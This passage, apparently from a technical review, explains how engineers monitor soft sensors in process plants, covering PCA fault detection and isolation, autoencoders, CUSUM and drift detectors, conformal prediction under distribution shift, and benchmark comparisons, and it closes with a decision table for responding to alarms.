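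limit = θ₁·[1 + c·h·√(2θ₂)/θ₁ + θ₂·h·(h − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h).

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the sums of the discarded eigenvalues, their squares and their cubes, h = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²), and c is the normal quantile (2.33 for 99%). The formula also gives 0.37 for the thermometers.

Both limits assume normally distributed readings from a steady process. When that assumption fails, the engineer can set the limit directly from data. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) sets each statistic's limit at an empirical quantile of its values on a tuning set kept separate from the training data. A model reconstructs its training records better than new ones, so a limit set on those records would be too low.

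A bias b in one thermometer adds ⅔b² to SPE, so a bias of about 0.74 is enough to reach the limit by itself. Cause A, the bias of 1.5, gives an SPE of 1.5, which is four times the limit. The monitor detects it at once, including under inferential control.

Causes B and C add nothing to SPE. In B, the new feed, T² is also zero, so the monitor cannot detect the problem and the plant has to rely on laboratory checks. In C, where someone has added 0.5 to every reading, T² is only 0.25, below the limit of 6.63. An intruder can hide a change from SPE by keeping the readings consistent with each other.

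A 99% limit also means one healthy reading in a hundred raises an alarm. A common remedy is to wait for confirmation. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a framework in which software agents respond to process faults. It monitors a simulated plant with PCA on 42 features, including 34 measurements and the controllers' outputs, and confirms a fault only after at least one statistic exceeds its limit for three consecutive samples, taken half a minute apart. The next table applies this rule to SPE for the thermometers, assuming the noise is independent between readings.

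| Bias in one thermometer | Error in the estimate | Readings above the SPE limit | Average wait for one reading above it | Average wait for three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 100 readings | 1,010,000 readings |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 22% | 5 | 130 |
| 0.74 | 0.25 | 56% | 2 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 88% | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 99.9% | 1 | 3 |

With two readings a minute, the rule reduces false alarms from one every 50 minutes to about one a year. Cause A then takes three readings to confirm instead of one, but a bias of 0.5 takes about an hour. The calculation underestimates false alarms because it assumes that errors are independent. Errors in real sensors last from one reading to the next, which makes long runs above the limit more common.

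### Finding the faulty sensor

After an SPE alarm, the engineer can compare each sensor's contribution to SPE, which is its squared residual, (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)². In cause A the residuals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the contributions are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The two healthy thermometers contribute a third of the SPE because the biased one raised the average used as their reconstruction, an effect engineers call smearing.

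Smearing can put a healthy sensor at the top of the list. Suppose one thermometer sits where the temperature swings three times as much as at the other two, and the engineer hasn't scaled the readings. The main component is then (3, 1, 1)/√11. An error of 1.1 in the first thermometer leaves residuals of 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3, so each healthy thermometer contributes 0.09 to the squared error and the faulty one only 0.04. Scaling would fix this example, but the imbalance can remain when there are many sensors and several components.

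A better method reconstructs each sensor from the others. The engineer assumes that sensor i is wrong, replaces its reading with the value that makes SPE smallest, and notes how far SPE falls. If rᵢ is the sensor's residual and cᵢ is the fraction of its own fault that remains in that residual (1 minus the sum of the squared entries in row i of P), then

estimated fault: fᵢ = rᵢ/cᵢ
fall in SPE: rᵢ²/cᵢ.

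This fall in SPE is called the reconstruction-based contribution. For three equal thermometers, cᵢ is ⅔. Replacing thermometer 1's reading in cause A gives an estimated fault of 1.5 and reduces SPE from 1.5 to 0, while replacing either of the other readings reduces it only to 1.125. In the example with unequal swings, SPE falls by 0.22 for the faulty thermometer and 0.10 for each healthy one, so this method identifies the faulty sensor when plain contributions don't.

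*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) gives the condition for this result. If the deviation lies exactly along one sensor's axis, no other sensor can have a larger reconstruction-based contribution, though the fault still smears into the other sensors' contributions. Plain contributions don't guarantee this. Even with reconstruction-based contributions, sensors can tie. With only two thermometers, for example, replacing either reading removes the whole discrepancy, so the monitor can detect the fault but can't locate it.

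The guarantee doesn't cover several simultaneous faults, and *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018) notes that contribution plots can also fail in that case. If thermometers 2 and 3 both read 1 too high, the residuals are the same as if thermometer 1 read 1 too low. Reconstruction then identifies thermometer 1, the only healthy instrument, as faulty. Removing it would increase the error of the estimate from 0.67 to 1.

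### Autoencoders and other learned models

PCA can represent only linear relations between sensors. Suppose x₁ varies evenly between −1 and 1 in normal operation and x₂ always equals x₁². PCA with one component ignores x₂ and reconstructs it as its average, ⅓. At x₁ = 0, the healthy reading x₂ = 0 has an SPE of 0.11. If the second sensor has a bias of 0.5, the SPE falls to 0.03, so the faulty reading looks more normal than the healthy one. A model that had learned the curve would give an SPE of 0 for the healthy reading and 0.25 for the faulty one.

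An autoencoder is a neural network that can learn such curves. Its encoder compresses the readings into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the readings from that list. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error on normal data, and the monitor then uses this error in the same way as SPE. The list must have fewer numbers than there are sensors, because otherwise the network could copy every input, including faults.

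*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that nonlinear models improve fault detection, although its methods aren't autoencoders. Its tests used ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman simulator running side by side, with a fault introduced into one. PCA with 22 components missed every fault, including two often considered undetectable, whereas the nonlinear methods detected faults. The paper attributes this result to control loops that make the relations between variables nonlinear. Because the paper proposes some of the methods it compares and uses simulated data, it doesn't establish how large the improvement would be in a plant.

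Other learned monitors predict the next readings from recent ones, so they can check how a process changes over time as well as its current state. PCA can do some of this if the engineer adds past readings as extra inputs, but Melo and colleagues note that this increases the number of parameters and components. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) combines a model of behaviour over time with a learned graph of how the variables influence each other. On one difficult Tennessee Eastman fault, the SPE of the competing methods often stayed below the limit after the fault began, while the new model detected it with both statistics.

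Locating a fault is harder with nonlinear models than with PCA. *ABIGX* (2023) notes that most attempts to extend reconstruction-based contributions to these models still treat each variable separately, even though the effect of one reading can depend on all the others.

### How an autoencoder can reproduce a fault

Reconstruction error works as an alarm only if a network trained on normal data reconstructs abnormal data badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and linear autoencoders can reconstruct abnormal data perfectly. Any point of the form Pt has zero reconstruction error, however large t is. If all three thermometers read 10, for example, their SPE is 0. A PCA monitor still raises an alarm because T² is 99, but an autoencoder that uses reconstruction error alone lacks this second check.

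Many nonlinear autoencoders have a similar weakness because they use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, no further units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear and can reconstruct points far outside normal operation. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on two-dimensional data and found large areas of almost perfect reconstruction well away from any training point. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, largely avoided this. But when the normal data formed two separate clusters, the sigmoid network had a strip of low error between them, so a monitor could classify readings there as normal.

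Bouman and Heskes then trained a network on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched for inputs that it reconstructed too well. They found an image resembling none of the three digits with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. The problem appeared in only some networks, depending on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and it sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Their search shows that such inputs exist, but not how often an ordinary sensor fault would produce one. They recommend a similar search before relying on an autoencoder. An engineer could also limit the encoded values, as T² does for PCA, but their experiments suggest that distances in the encoded space don't always separate faults from normal data.

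Contaminated training data cause the same kind of failure more directly, because an autoencoder readily learns to reconstruct faults in its training data. In *PATH* (2024), a benchmark for detectors that process data as they arrive, faulty sequences in the data used to set the detection threshold raised it and left a large gap between actual performance and the best possible.

### Comparing recent readings with past ones

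SPE and T² are calculated separately for each set of readings. A distribution test compares a window of recent readings with those from a reference period, so it can detect a shift too small to stand out in any one set.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one sensor. For each value v, it computes the fraction of readings below v in each period, and its statistic D is the largest difference between the two fractions. If the n reference readings and m recent ones are all independent, the 99% limit for D is about 1.63·√((n + m)/(nm)). With 10,000 reference readings and 100 recent ones, the limit is 0.16. In cause C the readings rise by 0.5, or about half a standard deviation, which makes the expected difference 0.19. The test would therefore usually detect a change that SPE can't. But it can't distinguish cause C from a real rise in composition, and it wouldn't detect either cause B or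 cause C under inferential control.

To compare many sensors at once, an engineer can use the maximum mean discrepancy. It relies on a function k that is close to 1 for two similar sets of readings and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. With x and x′ drawn from the reference period and z and z′ from the recent one,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(x, z)].

If the periods have the same distribution, readings from different periods are as similar on average as readings from the same period, and the result is zero. Unlike separate tests on each sensor, this test can detect a change in how the sensors vary together. It also avoids the increased risk of false alarms from repeated testing. Fifty independent tests at the 99% level have a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

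Autocorrelation makes both tests much harder to use. At the correlation of 0.99 used earlier, a window as informative as 100 independent readings needs about 19,900 actual ones, which take about a week to collect at two a minute. Applying the standard limit to 100 consecutive readings will cause almost constant alarms, because the process hardly moves in that time and the readings can't resemble those from the whole reference period.

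### Alarms when the operating mode changes

All these methods measure how much the readings differ from past normal data, and a planned change of product or load can make them differ more than a fault does. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this on three modes of the Tennessee Eastman simulator, with the two products in mass ratios of 50:50, 90:10 and 10:90. An autoencoder trained on one mode raised an alarm every time the plant moved to another, with reconstruction errors above 10,000. Islam and Carden count these alarms as successful detections because they use an unannounced mode change to represent an attack, but in a plant making a scheduled change they would all be false alarms.

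Training one model on all modes removes most of those alarms but makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a second product normally makes thermometer 1 read 1.5 above the others. A monitor trained only on the first product will raise an alarm at every changeover. One trained on both products has to treat the readings 1.5, 0, 0 as normal, so it can't detect cause A while the plant makes the first product.

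Islam and Carden's pooled autoencoder flagged as few as two of nine transition runs. These runs moved between modes that the model had learned to treat as normal, so the misses are weaker evidence of a blind spot than they would otherwise be. In their more informative test on 28 ordinary faults, a faulty reading had a higher reconstruction error than a healthy one 72% of the time with separate models and 68% with the pooled model. The gain from separate models is modest, and the monitor needs an input specifying which product the plant is making.

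*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. An alarm after a planned change can still be useful. If the soft sensor was trained on the same records as the monitor, the alarm shows that the soft sensor is also working outside its training data, even though the process is healthy. The readings alone don't show whether its estimate has become less accurate.

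### A bank of recurrent networks with guarantees

Neural monitors usually have no proof of how they respond to a fault. Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees*, designed one with proven limits on its response. It uses a separate recurrent network for each sensor. Each network receives the system's known inputs and all the sensor readings, and outputs a single number rᵢ, the residual for its sensor.

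Training requires only healthy records. The researchers add an artificial fault fᵢ to the readings of sensor i and train network i so that its output, the residual rᵢ, matches that fault, by minimising the sum of (rᵢ − fᵢ)² over time. The residual should then be near zero for a healthy sensor and estimate the size of the fault for a faulty one.

The structure of the networks guarantees their stability whatever weights the training produces. For bounded inputs, each network forgets its starting state exponentially fast, so an early disturbance can't affect it indefinitely. Two further limits compare a run with a sensor fault to the same run without it. With ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squares over time, and Δrᵢ for the change in the residual,

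fault in sensor i: ‖Δrᵢ‖ ≤ √(β/q)·‖fᵢ‖
faults in other sensors only: ‖Δrᵢ‖ ≤ √(γ/q)·‖f‖.

The designer chooses the positive constants β, γ and q, with γ much smaller than q and q much smaller than β. If γ/q is 0.01, faults in other sensors are guaranteed to change residual i by at most a tenth of their own size.

The guarantee for a sensor's own fault is much weaker because it is also an upper limit, which a network that always output zero would satisfy. Ghanipoor and colleagues describe a large β/q as necessary but not sufficient for sensitivity, and leave a sufficient condition to future work. Detection depends on how well the network has learned from the artificial faults.

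The proof also assumes that the two runs have the same starting state and the same data apart from the faulty readings, so it does not cover a faulty sensor in a control loop. The limits apply only to the difference that a sensor fault makes, so they do not keep the residual near zero when the process itself changes.

A small γ also limits how much a network can check one sensor against the others. For the three thermometers, the obvious residual is x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2, which also responds to faults in x₂ and x₃. The method therefore suits systems in which known inputs largely determine the readings.

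The researchers simulated a vehicle rolling from side to side on a nonlinear suspension, with the road height under each tyre as a known input and four sensors for relative positions and speeds. They trained the networks on 20 data sets and tested them on 1,000 more from the same distributions, with faults in the first sensor, the second or both. Every test fault was a combination of sine waves with amplitudes of up to 0.1, and the average root mean squared error of the residuals ranged from 0.004 to 0.009. The paper sets no alarm thresholds and reports no false alarm rates or detection delays. Because the system equations contain no measurement noise and the faults were all built from sine waves, the results don't show how the method would handle a noisy plant or a slowly drifting sensor.

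### Detection rates, false alarms and delays on process data

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of detection methods. It follows the same group's *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023), which tested 27 deep detectors. The new study tested 26 deep and four classical methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real pilot-scale distillation plant. It scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of alarms that are correct) and recall (the fraction of faults detected). The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plant.

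| Pilot-plant data | Average F1 | Best deep method | Best classical method | Faulty share of test data | F1 of a constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.588 | 41% | 0.58 |
| Poly(oxymethylene) ethers | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.666 | 36% | 0.53 |
| Water | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.433 | 25% | 0.40 |

The last column gives the F1 of a constant alarm, calculated from the faulty share s of the test data. Such an alarm has a precision of s and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2s/(1 + s). The comparison is approximate because Hartung and colleagues score overlapping time intervals instead of individual readings, but it suggests that the average detector was little better than a constant alarm, and possibly worse on the butanol data.

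They say performance fell because the real faults developed gradually, controllers compensated for them, and the sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than in the simulator. The simulator is also a very easy test. According to results they cite, an untrained autoencoder can reach an F1 above 0.93 on it. The F1 of 0.896 that *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* reports on the same simulator is therefore weak evidence that the method would work in a plant.

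Operators can't tell from an F1 score how many false alarms to expect. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, instead fixed the false alarm rate at 0.1% of readings, which would mean about three a day at two readings a minute. Islam and Carden's limit, at the 95th percentile of normal errors, would produce about one an hour at their three-minute sampling interval. Blakely altered normal records from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility in the same ways, then tested 11 detectors on them. At moderate severity, the classical methods detected essentially every instance of six of the seven disturbances on the simulator. Detection rates were different on the sodium facility's data, and the neural methods had the lowest.

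This conflicts with the results of Hartung and colleagues, whose best deep methods beat the best classical ones on all three plant data sets. The studies differ in their plants, disturbances and scores, so the cause of the conflict is uncertain. A detector can have a good F1 score at its best threshold and still miss most faults at a threshold strict enough for a control room. Blakely's alterations also leave out the controllers' response, which Hartung and colleagues consider important. An engineer choosing a monitor should therefore compare PCA with any neural candidate on the plant's own records, at a false alarm rate its operators can accept.

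Few comparisons report detection delay, and the usual scores can't replace it. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines the fault detection rate as the percentage of faulty samples that raise an alarm, so the rate depends partly on how long the test runs. One of that paper's test faults is a drift of 0.01 per sample lasting 300 samples. If one of the three thermometers drifted in this way, its bias would reach 0.74 after about 74 samples. Ignoring noise, the detection rate would be 75%, or 98% if the test lasted 3,000 samples, but the delay would be 74 samples in both cases. In the *PATH* benchmark, the method with the best F1 also had a high average delay, partly because it missed many faults. For distillation faults that develop over 10 to 60 minutes, Hartung and colleagues expect an unavoidable trade-off between reliable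 detection and a quick alarm.

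## Detecting process changes with late reference measurements

In cause B, the new feed, the process changes but the readings look normal. A monitor that receives only readings cannot detect such a change, because it calculates a statistic s(x) from those readings. If p(x) is the same after the change, so is the distribution of s(x), and the monitor raises alarms no more often than before. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, make the same point about any check based on a model's inputs. The engineer therefore has to compare the estimates with reference measurements.

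### Charting the difference between estimate and laboratory value

When a laboratory result arrives, the engineer subtracts it from the estimate the model gave when the sample was taken:

d(t) = ŷ(t) − y(t).

Subtracting the late reference measurement from the current estimate would include any process changes since the sample was taken. In normal operation, d should average zero. In cause B, it averages 0.5, even under inferential control, because the controller moves the estimate and the true composition together.

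Suppose d has a standard deviation σ of 0.30. The thermometers account for only 0.12 of this. The remaining 0.28 or so comes from sampling and laboratory error (the two combine as squares). A control chart plots the mean of n differences and raises an alarm when

|mean of d| > 3σ/√n.

If the differences are independent and normally distributed, a healthy process exceeds this limit 0.27% of the time. The limit is 0.90 for a single difference, 0.52 for the mean of three and 0.45 for the mean of four. A shift of 0.5 should therefore exceed the limit after four samples, which takes four days at one sample a day, plus the laboratory's time to analyze the last one. In those four days, a plant with hourly estimates will have used about 96 wrong ones. Random error can delay detection further, because with this shift the mean of four differences exceeds 0.45 only 63% of the time.

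More frequent sampling shortens the wait in proportion. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that laboratories measure the melt flow rate of polypropylene every two to eight hours, so four samples would take 8 to 32 hours. More precise references also help. If the laboratory analysed each sample twice, with independent errors, σ would fall to 0.23 and two samples would be enough.

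The chart can't show which of the two values is wrong. *Soft Sensor* (Funatsu, 2016) lists the opposite use of the comparison, in which engineers rely on the soft sensor to detect a faulty analyser.

### CUSUM

A chart of single differences ignores earlier evidence, so four moderately high values in a row don't raise an alarm. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds them up:

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + d(n) − k), with an alarm when S(n) > h.

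The allowance k keeps the sum near zero in normal operation, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. A second sum with −d in place of d detects shifts in the other direction. For cause B, k is 0.25. Without random error, the sum rises by 0.25 per sample and passes a limit of 0.90 at the fourth sample, when it reaches 1.00.

The next table compares the methods on independent normal differences. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation and count alarms in both directions.

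| Method | Limit | Samples between false alarms | Samples to detect a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single differences | 0.90 | 370 | 11 |
| Separate groups of four | 0.45 | 1,480 | 6 |
| CUSUM | 0.60 | about 70 | 3 |
| CUSUM | 0.90 | about 370 | 4 |
| CUSUM | 1.20 | about 2,000 | 5 to 6 |

At one false alarm a year, CUSUM detects cause B in about four days on average, while the chart of single differences takes eleven. Raising the CUSUM limit from 0.90 to 1.20 delays detection by about one day and makes false alarms one fifth as frequent.

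CUSUM also accumulates small errors unrelated to the process. A lasting laboratory bias of 0.1 would reduce the time between alarms from a year to about four months. Differences that stay high or low for several days have a similar effect, so the engineer should set h from past differences if there are enough of them.

### A drift detector with an adaptive window

Both charts require σ, and CUSUM also requires a target shift. Machine-learning engineers often use drift detectors that need neither. One of these, adaptive windowing (ADWIN), keeps a window of n recent differences and tries every division of it into n₀ older and n₁ newer values. It drops the older values and signals a change when the two averages differ by more than

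ε = √(2σ²L/m) + 2RL/(3m),

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and L = ln(2n/δ). Here σ² is the variance of the current window, R is the range the differences can take, and δ is an upper limit on the chance of a false signal at each step.

This limit holds for any distribution within the range R, but that generality makes detection slow. With a year of normal daily differences, a range of −1.5 to 1.5, and δ = 0.05, ε falls below 0.5 only after 79 new laboratory values have arrived, more than eleven weeks after cause B begins. Reducing δ to 0.005 extends the wait to 104 values. ADWIN is better suited to a plant with an online analyser. With one measurement every six minutes, the wait at δ = 0.05 is about eight hours, or longer if neighbouring errors are correlated.

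### Conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction uses any model's past errors to build an interval around its output, which shows operators how far they can trust the estimate. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the common split version. The engineer sets aside n laboratory values not used in training and calculates a score |y − ŷ| for each, where y is the laboratory value and ŷ is the model's estimate. For an interval that should miss the true value a fraction α of the time, the engineer sorts the scores in increasing order and takes q as the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The interval is ŷ ± q. With 99 values and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score.

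The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the others, so it exceeds q at most 10% of the time, whatever the model or the distribution of the errors.

In the column example, q is 1.645 × 0.30, or about 0.49. After the new feed arrives, the differences centre on 0.5 and the new scores no longer rank evenly among the old ones. The interval stays at ±0.49 but now covers only about 49% of laboratory values.

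*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes exchangeability as a formal version of a stable, in-control process, and combines conformal methods with control charts. One such method calculates a p-value, which is the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score. An engineer can raise an alarm when the p-value is small, without assuming normal errors. But with n past scores, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so matching the control chart's false alarm rate of 0.27% requires about 370 past laboratory values, or a year of daily samples.

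Repeated measurements from one batch or machine can break exchangeability even without a shift. Lawal and colleagues tested this on simulated jet engines. When the calibration data came from engines also used for training, nominal 95% intervals covered 90% of values from new engines. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, the intervals covered 96%. The earlier rule about keeping each batch whole therefore applies to calibration data too.

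The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025), conformal calibration brought coverage closer to the 95% target in a test on plastic deformation. But in the worst test sample, the interval covered only 53% of the stress field, and the prediction error was 29%.

### Adjusting the interval after each miss

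Gibbs and Candès avoid the assumption of exchangeability by changing the interval's level as results come in. Their adaptive rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the interval missed the laboratory value and 0 if it covered it. With a target α of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.05, a miss changes the level from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055. In the example, this widens the interval from ±0.49 to ±0.58. If the interval had covered the value, the level would have risen to 0.105 and the interval would have narrowed very slightly.

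After T laboratory values, the fraction of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT),

whatever the process does. With γ = 0.05 and a starting level of 0.1, this is 19/T, or about 5 percentage points after a year of daily samples. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it is 50 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The limit also says nothing about when the misses occur, so they may all fall in the weeks after a feed change.

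A small step size also adapts slowly in practice. After cause B, the interval has to widen to ±0.88 to cover 90% of laboratory values. If the engineer keeps the old calibration scores, a step size of 0.005 takes about ten weeks of daily samples to bring coverage back to roughly 80%. A step size of 0.05 takes about a week, but three misses in a row push the level below zero, and the interval then stays infinitely wide for at least another week. Infinite intervals count as covering the value, so they help the rule meet its guarantee even though they give the operator no information.

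Engineers can also recalculate the scores from recent data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the original theory, though not the long-run limit above, assumes a fixed set of reference scores, which is a poor choice during a shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) includes an algorithm that avoids relying on one step size by running several at once and giving more weight to those that have recently done well.

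### What late and missing labels do to the adaptive rule

The original rule needs each result before it sets the next interval. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses results that arrive τ steps late, so that the result for time t can only change the level at time t + τ. The rule then splits into τ separate sequences. With τ = 3, for example, samples 1, 4 and 7 belong to one sequence and samples 2, 5 and 8 to another, and each sequence uses a third of the data. The long-run limit is τ times larger. For daily samples with results three days late and γ = 0.05, it is 16 percentage points after a year instead of 5.

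Two other papers reach similar results. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates the level whenever a result arrives and finds that the constants in its guarantees grow in proportion to the longest delay. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each step of delay, which requires a known upper limit on how late a result can be. A plant whose laboratory closes at weekends would have to plan for its longest delay between sample and result.

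El Halabi and Brandt also used simulations to test how useful late results are. They scored intervals by their width plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. When errors were independent, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.128 worsened the score from about 4.15 to 4.43 at every delay. When each error had a correlation of 0.99 with the next, the score fell to about 2.3 at the shortest delay, though coverage also fell to between 83% and 86%, below the 90% target. This correlation fades over about 100 steps, and in general most of the benefit disappeared once the delay was as long as the correlation lasted. A day-old laboratory value can therefore do little to correct for errors that last an hour, but it remains informative about a lasting change such as cause B.

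If the laboratory finishes each daily analysis before the next sample, the rule has no extra delay, but most of the hourly estimates still have no reference. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes research on late results from research on results that arrive immediately or never. Laboratory references can be late or missing altogether. The coverage guarantee applies only to the sampled moments, so sampling only during steady operation gives little information about the intervals during a change of load.

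### Coverage under shift in recent tests

Lawal and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. They tested 12 methods on seven public engineering data sets, including concrete strength, power plant output and a gas sensor, and tuned every method on the training conditions alone. The task is the same kind of regression that a chemical plant's soft sensor performs, though none of the data sets comes from one. The tests included a mild shift, where the new conditions overlapped with the old ones, and a severe shift, where the new conditions required extrapolation or belonged to a new regime, such as an unseen engine fault. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for seven of the methods.

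| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift | Interval width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
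| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The conformal Gaussian process had the best coverage under severe shift, but its average interval spanned two thirds of the target's full range. Tuning didn't help under severe shift, because gains on the training conditions did not predict gains there.

The gas sensor is the closest of the seven to a soft sensor in service. It estimates carbon monoxide on an Italian street from five sensor channels plus temperature and humidity, with a certified analyser as the reference. Lawal and colleagues trained the models on data from before December 2004 and tested them on the months that followed. For each input, at most 1.6% of the new values fell outside the earlier range, so range checks would have raised few alarms. Coverage was 93% to 97% on held-out data from the earlier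 months. From December to March it was 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble, 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process and 86% to 93% for a conformal quantile method. The loss appeared as soon as the season changed, and tests on the earlier data did not reveal it.

Weighted conformal prediction is designed for input shift. It gives more weight to calibration records whose readings resemble the new ones, and returns an infinite interval when too few do. In the severe tests, it returned infinite intervals for 85% of points on average, and for 98% on the data sets that required extrapolation. This is sensible for unfamiliar inputs, but the method can't correct for a relation change. In cause B, the readings have the same distribution as before, so every record keeps its weight and coverage is still only 49%.

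Laboratory values taken after the shift can show that a model's intervals have lost coverage. Across the methods and data sets, models whose error grew more also tended to lose more coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Lawal and colleagues therefore recommend treating a rise in error on the first few new labels as a sign that the intervals have failed. It is not yet known how few labels an adaptive method needs to restore coverage.

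### When ensembles and Bayesian networks stay confident and wrong

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different starting weights. Each network j gives an estimate μⱼ and a noise variance σⱼ², and the ensemble combines them as

total variance = average of the σⱼ² + variance of the μⱼ.

The second term should grow when unfamiliar data make the networks' predictions differ. Bayesian neural networks produce the same two terms by drawing many sets of weights from a learned distribution, and Monte Carlo dropout produces them by switching off random units in each run.

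For a frozen model, both terms depend only on the readings. In cause B the readings look normal, so the networks' predictions stay as close together as before and the interval does not widen. The ±0.59 interval that covered 95% of laboratory values before the new feed covers 62% afterwards. Adding more networks or using different types doesn't help. For example, the seven thickener models agreed closely under hidden shift, which would have been falsely reassuring.

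Networks can also agree when they extrapolate. In the earlier example, y = x² and all the training data lie near x = 1. Five networks might learn straight lines with slopes between 1.95 and 2.05. At x = 2 they predict values between 2.95 and 3.05, but the true value is 4. The ensembles tested by Lawal and colleagues did better. Their intervals were usually wider where their errors were larger, though not by enough. Rescaling might correct this, but the study did not test it. Tree models gave no comparable warning. When trained on buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25% and tested at 40%, they predicted the heating load they had learned at 25%, and their 95% intervals covered at most 4% of the true values.

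A Bayesian model can also be overconfident when its assumptions are wrong. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) cites this risk as a reason to prefer conformal intervals. *Slack More, Predict Better* notes that most soft sensors built on probabilistic latent-variable models implicitly assume that the process stays in a normal operating region and that the model does not have to extrapolate far.

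Good coverage on ordinary validation data doesn't rule out either problem. *In-situ and Non-contact Etch Depth Prediction in Plasma Etching via Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 68.25% of validation samples fell within one standard deviation of a Bayesian network's estimate and 7.94% fell outside two. Those percentages match 43 and 5 samples out of 63. The result is consistent with good calibration, but a sample that small can't confirm it, and the test included no deliberate shift.

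Coverage can be misleading if the engineer calculates it against the model's own predictions. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* warns that a wrong but internally consistent model can then still show nominal coverage. It proposes comparing the combined estimate with the individual sensors after correcting their biases. This could expose one faulty thermometer but not cause B, in which all three thermometers agree with the wrong estimate.

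Tong and colleagues' soft sensor, which asks a large language model for the estimate, has a related weakness. One version repeats each prediction ten times and computes a confidence interval from the answers. The spread of the answers measures how consistent the language model is. If the feed changes and all the examples in the prompt come from the old feed, the answers can be consistent but all wrong by the same amount.

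## Finding the cause of an alarm and choosing the response

An alarm shows that the readings or the estimate's error have changed, but the right repair depends on the cause. If engineers retrain a model to agree with a faulty analyser, for example, they build the analyser's error into the model's later estimates. Engineers can narrow down the cause by checking the SPE, the error against the reference measurement, and the plant's records of maintenance, feeds and products.

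### A decision table

| SPE | Error against the reference | Records | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, traced to one sensor | Large | Work on that sensor, or nothing | Sensor fault | Drop the sensor from the estimate and repair it |
| High, traced to one sensor | Small | Work on that sensor, or nothing | Fault in a sensor with little weight, or one too recent for the last sample to show | Repair the sensor and take a new sample |
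| High across many sensors | Large | New feed, product or equipment | Process outside the range of the training data | Stop using the estimate for control and update the model |
| High across many sensors | Small | Planned change of load, product or control | Unfamiliar condition that the model can handle | Keep the estimate but sample more often |
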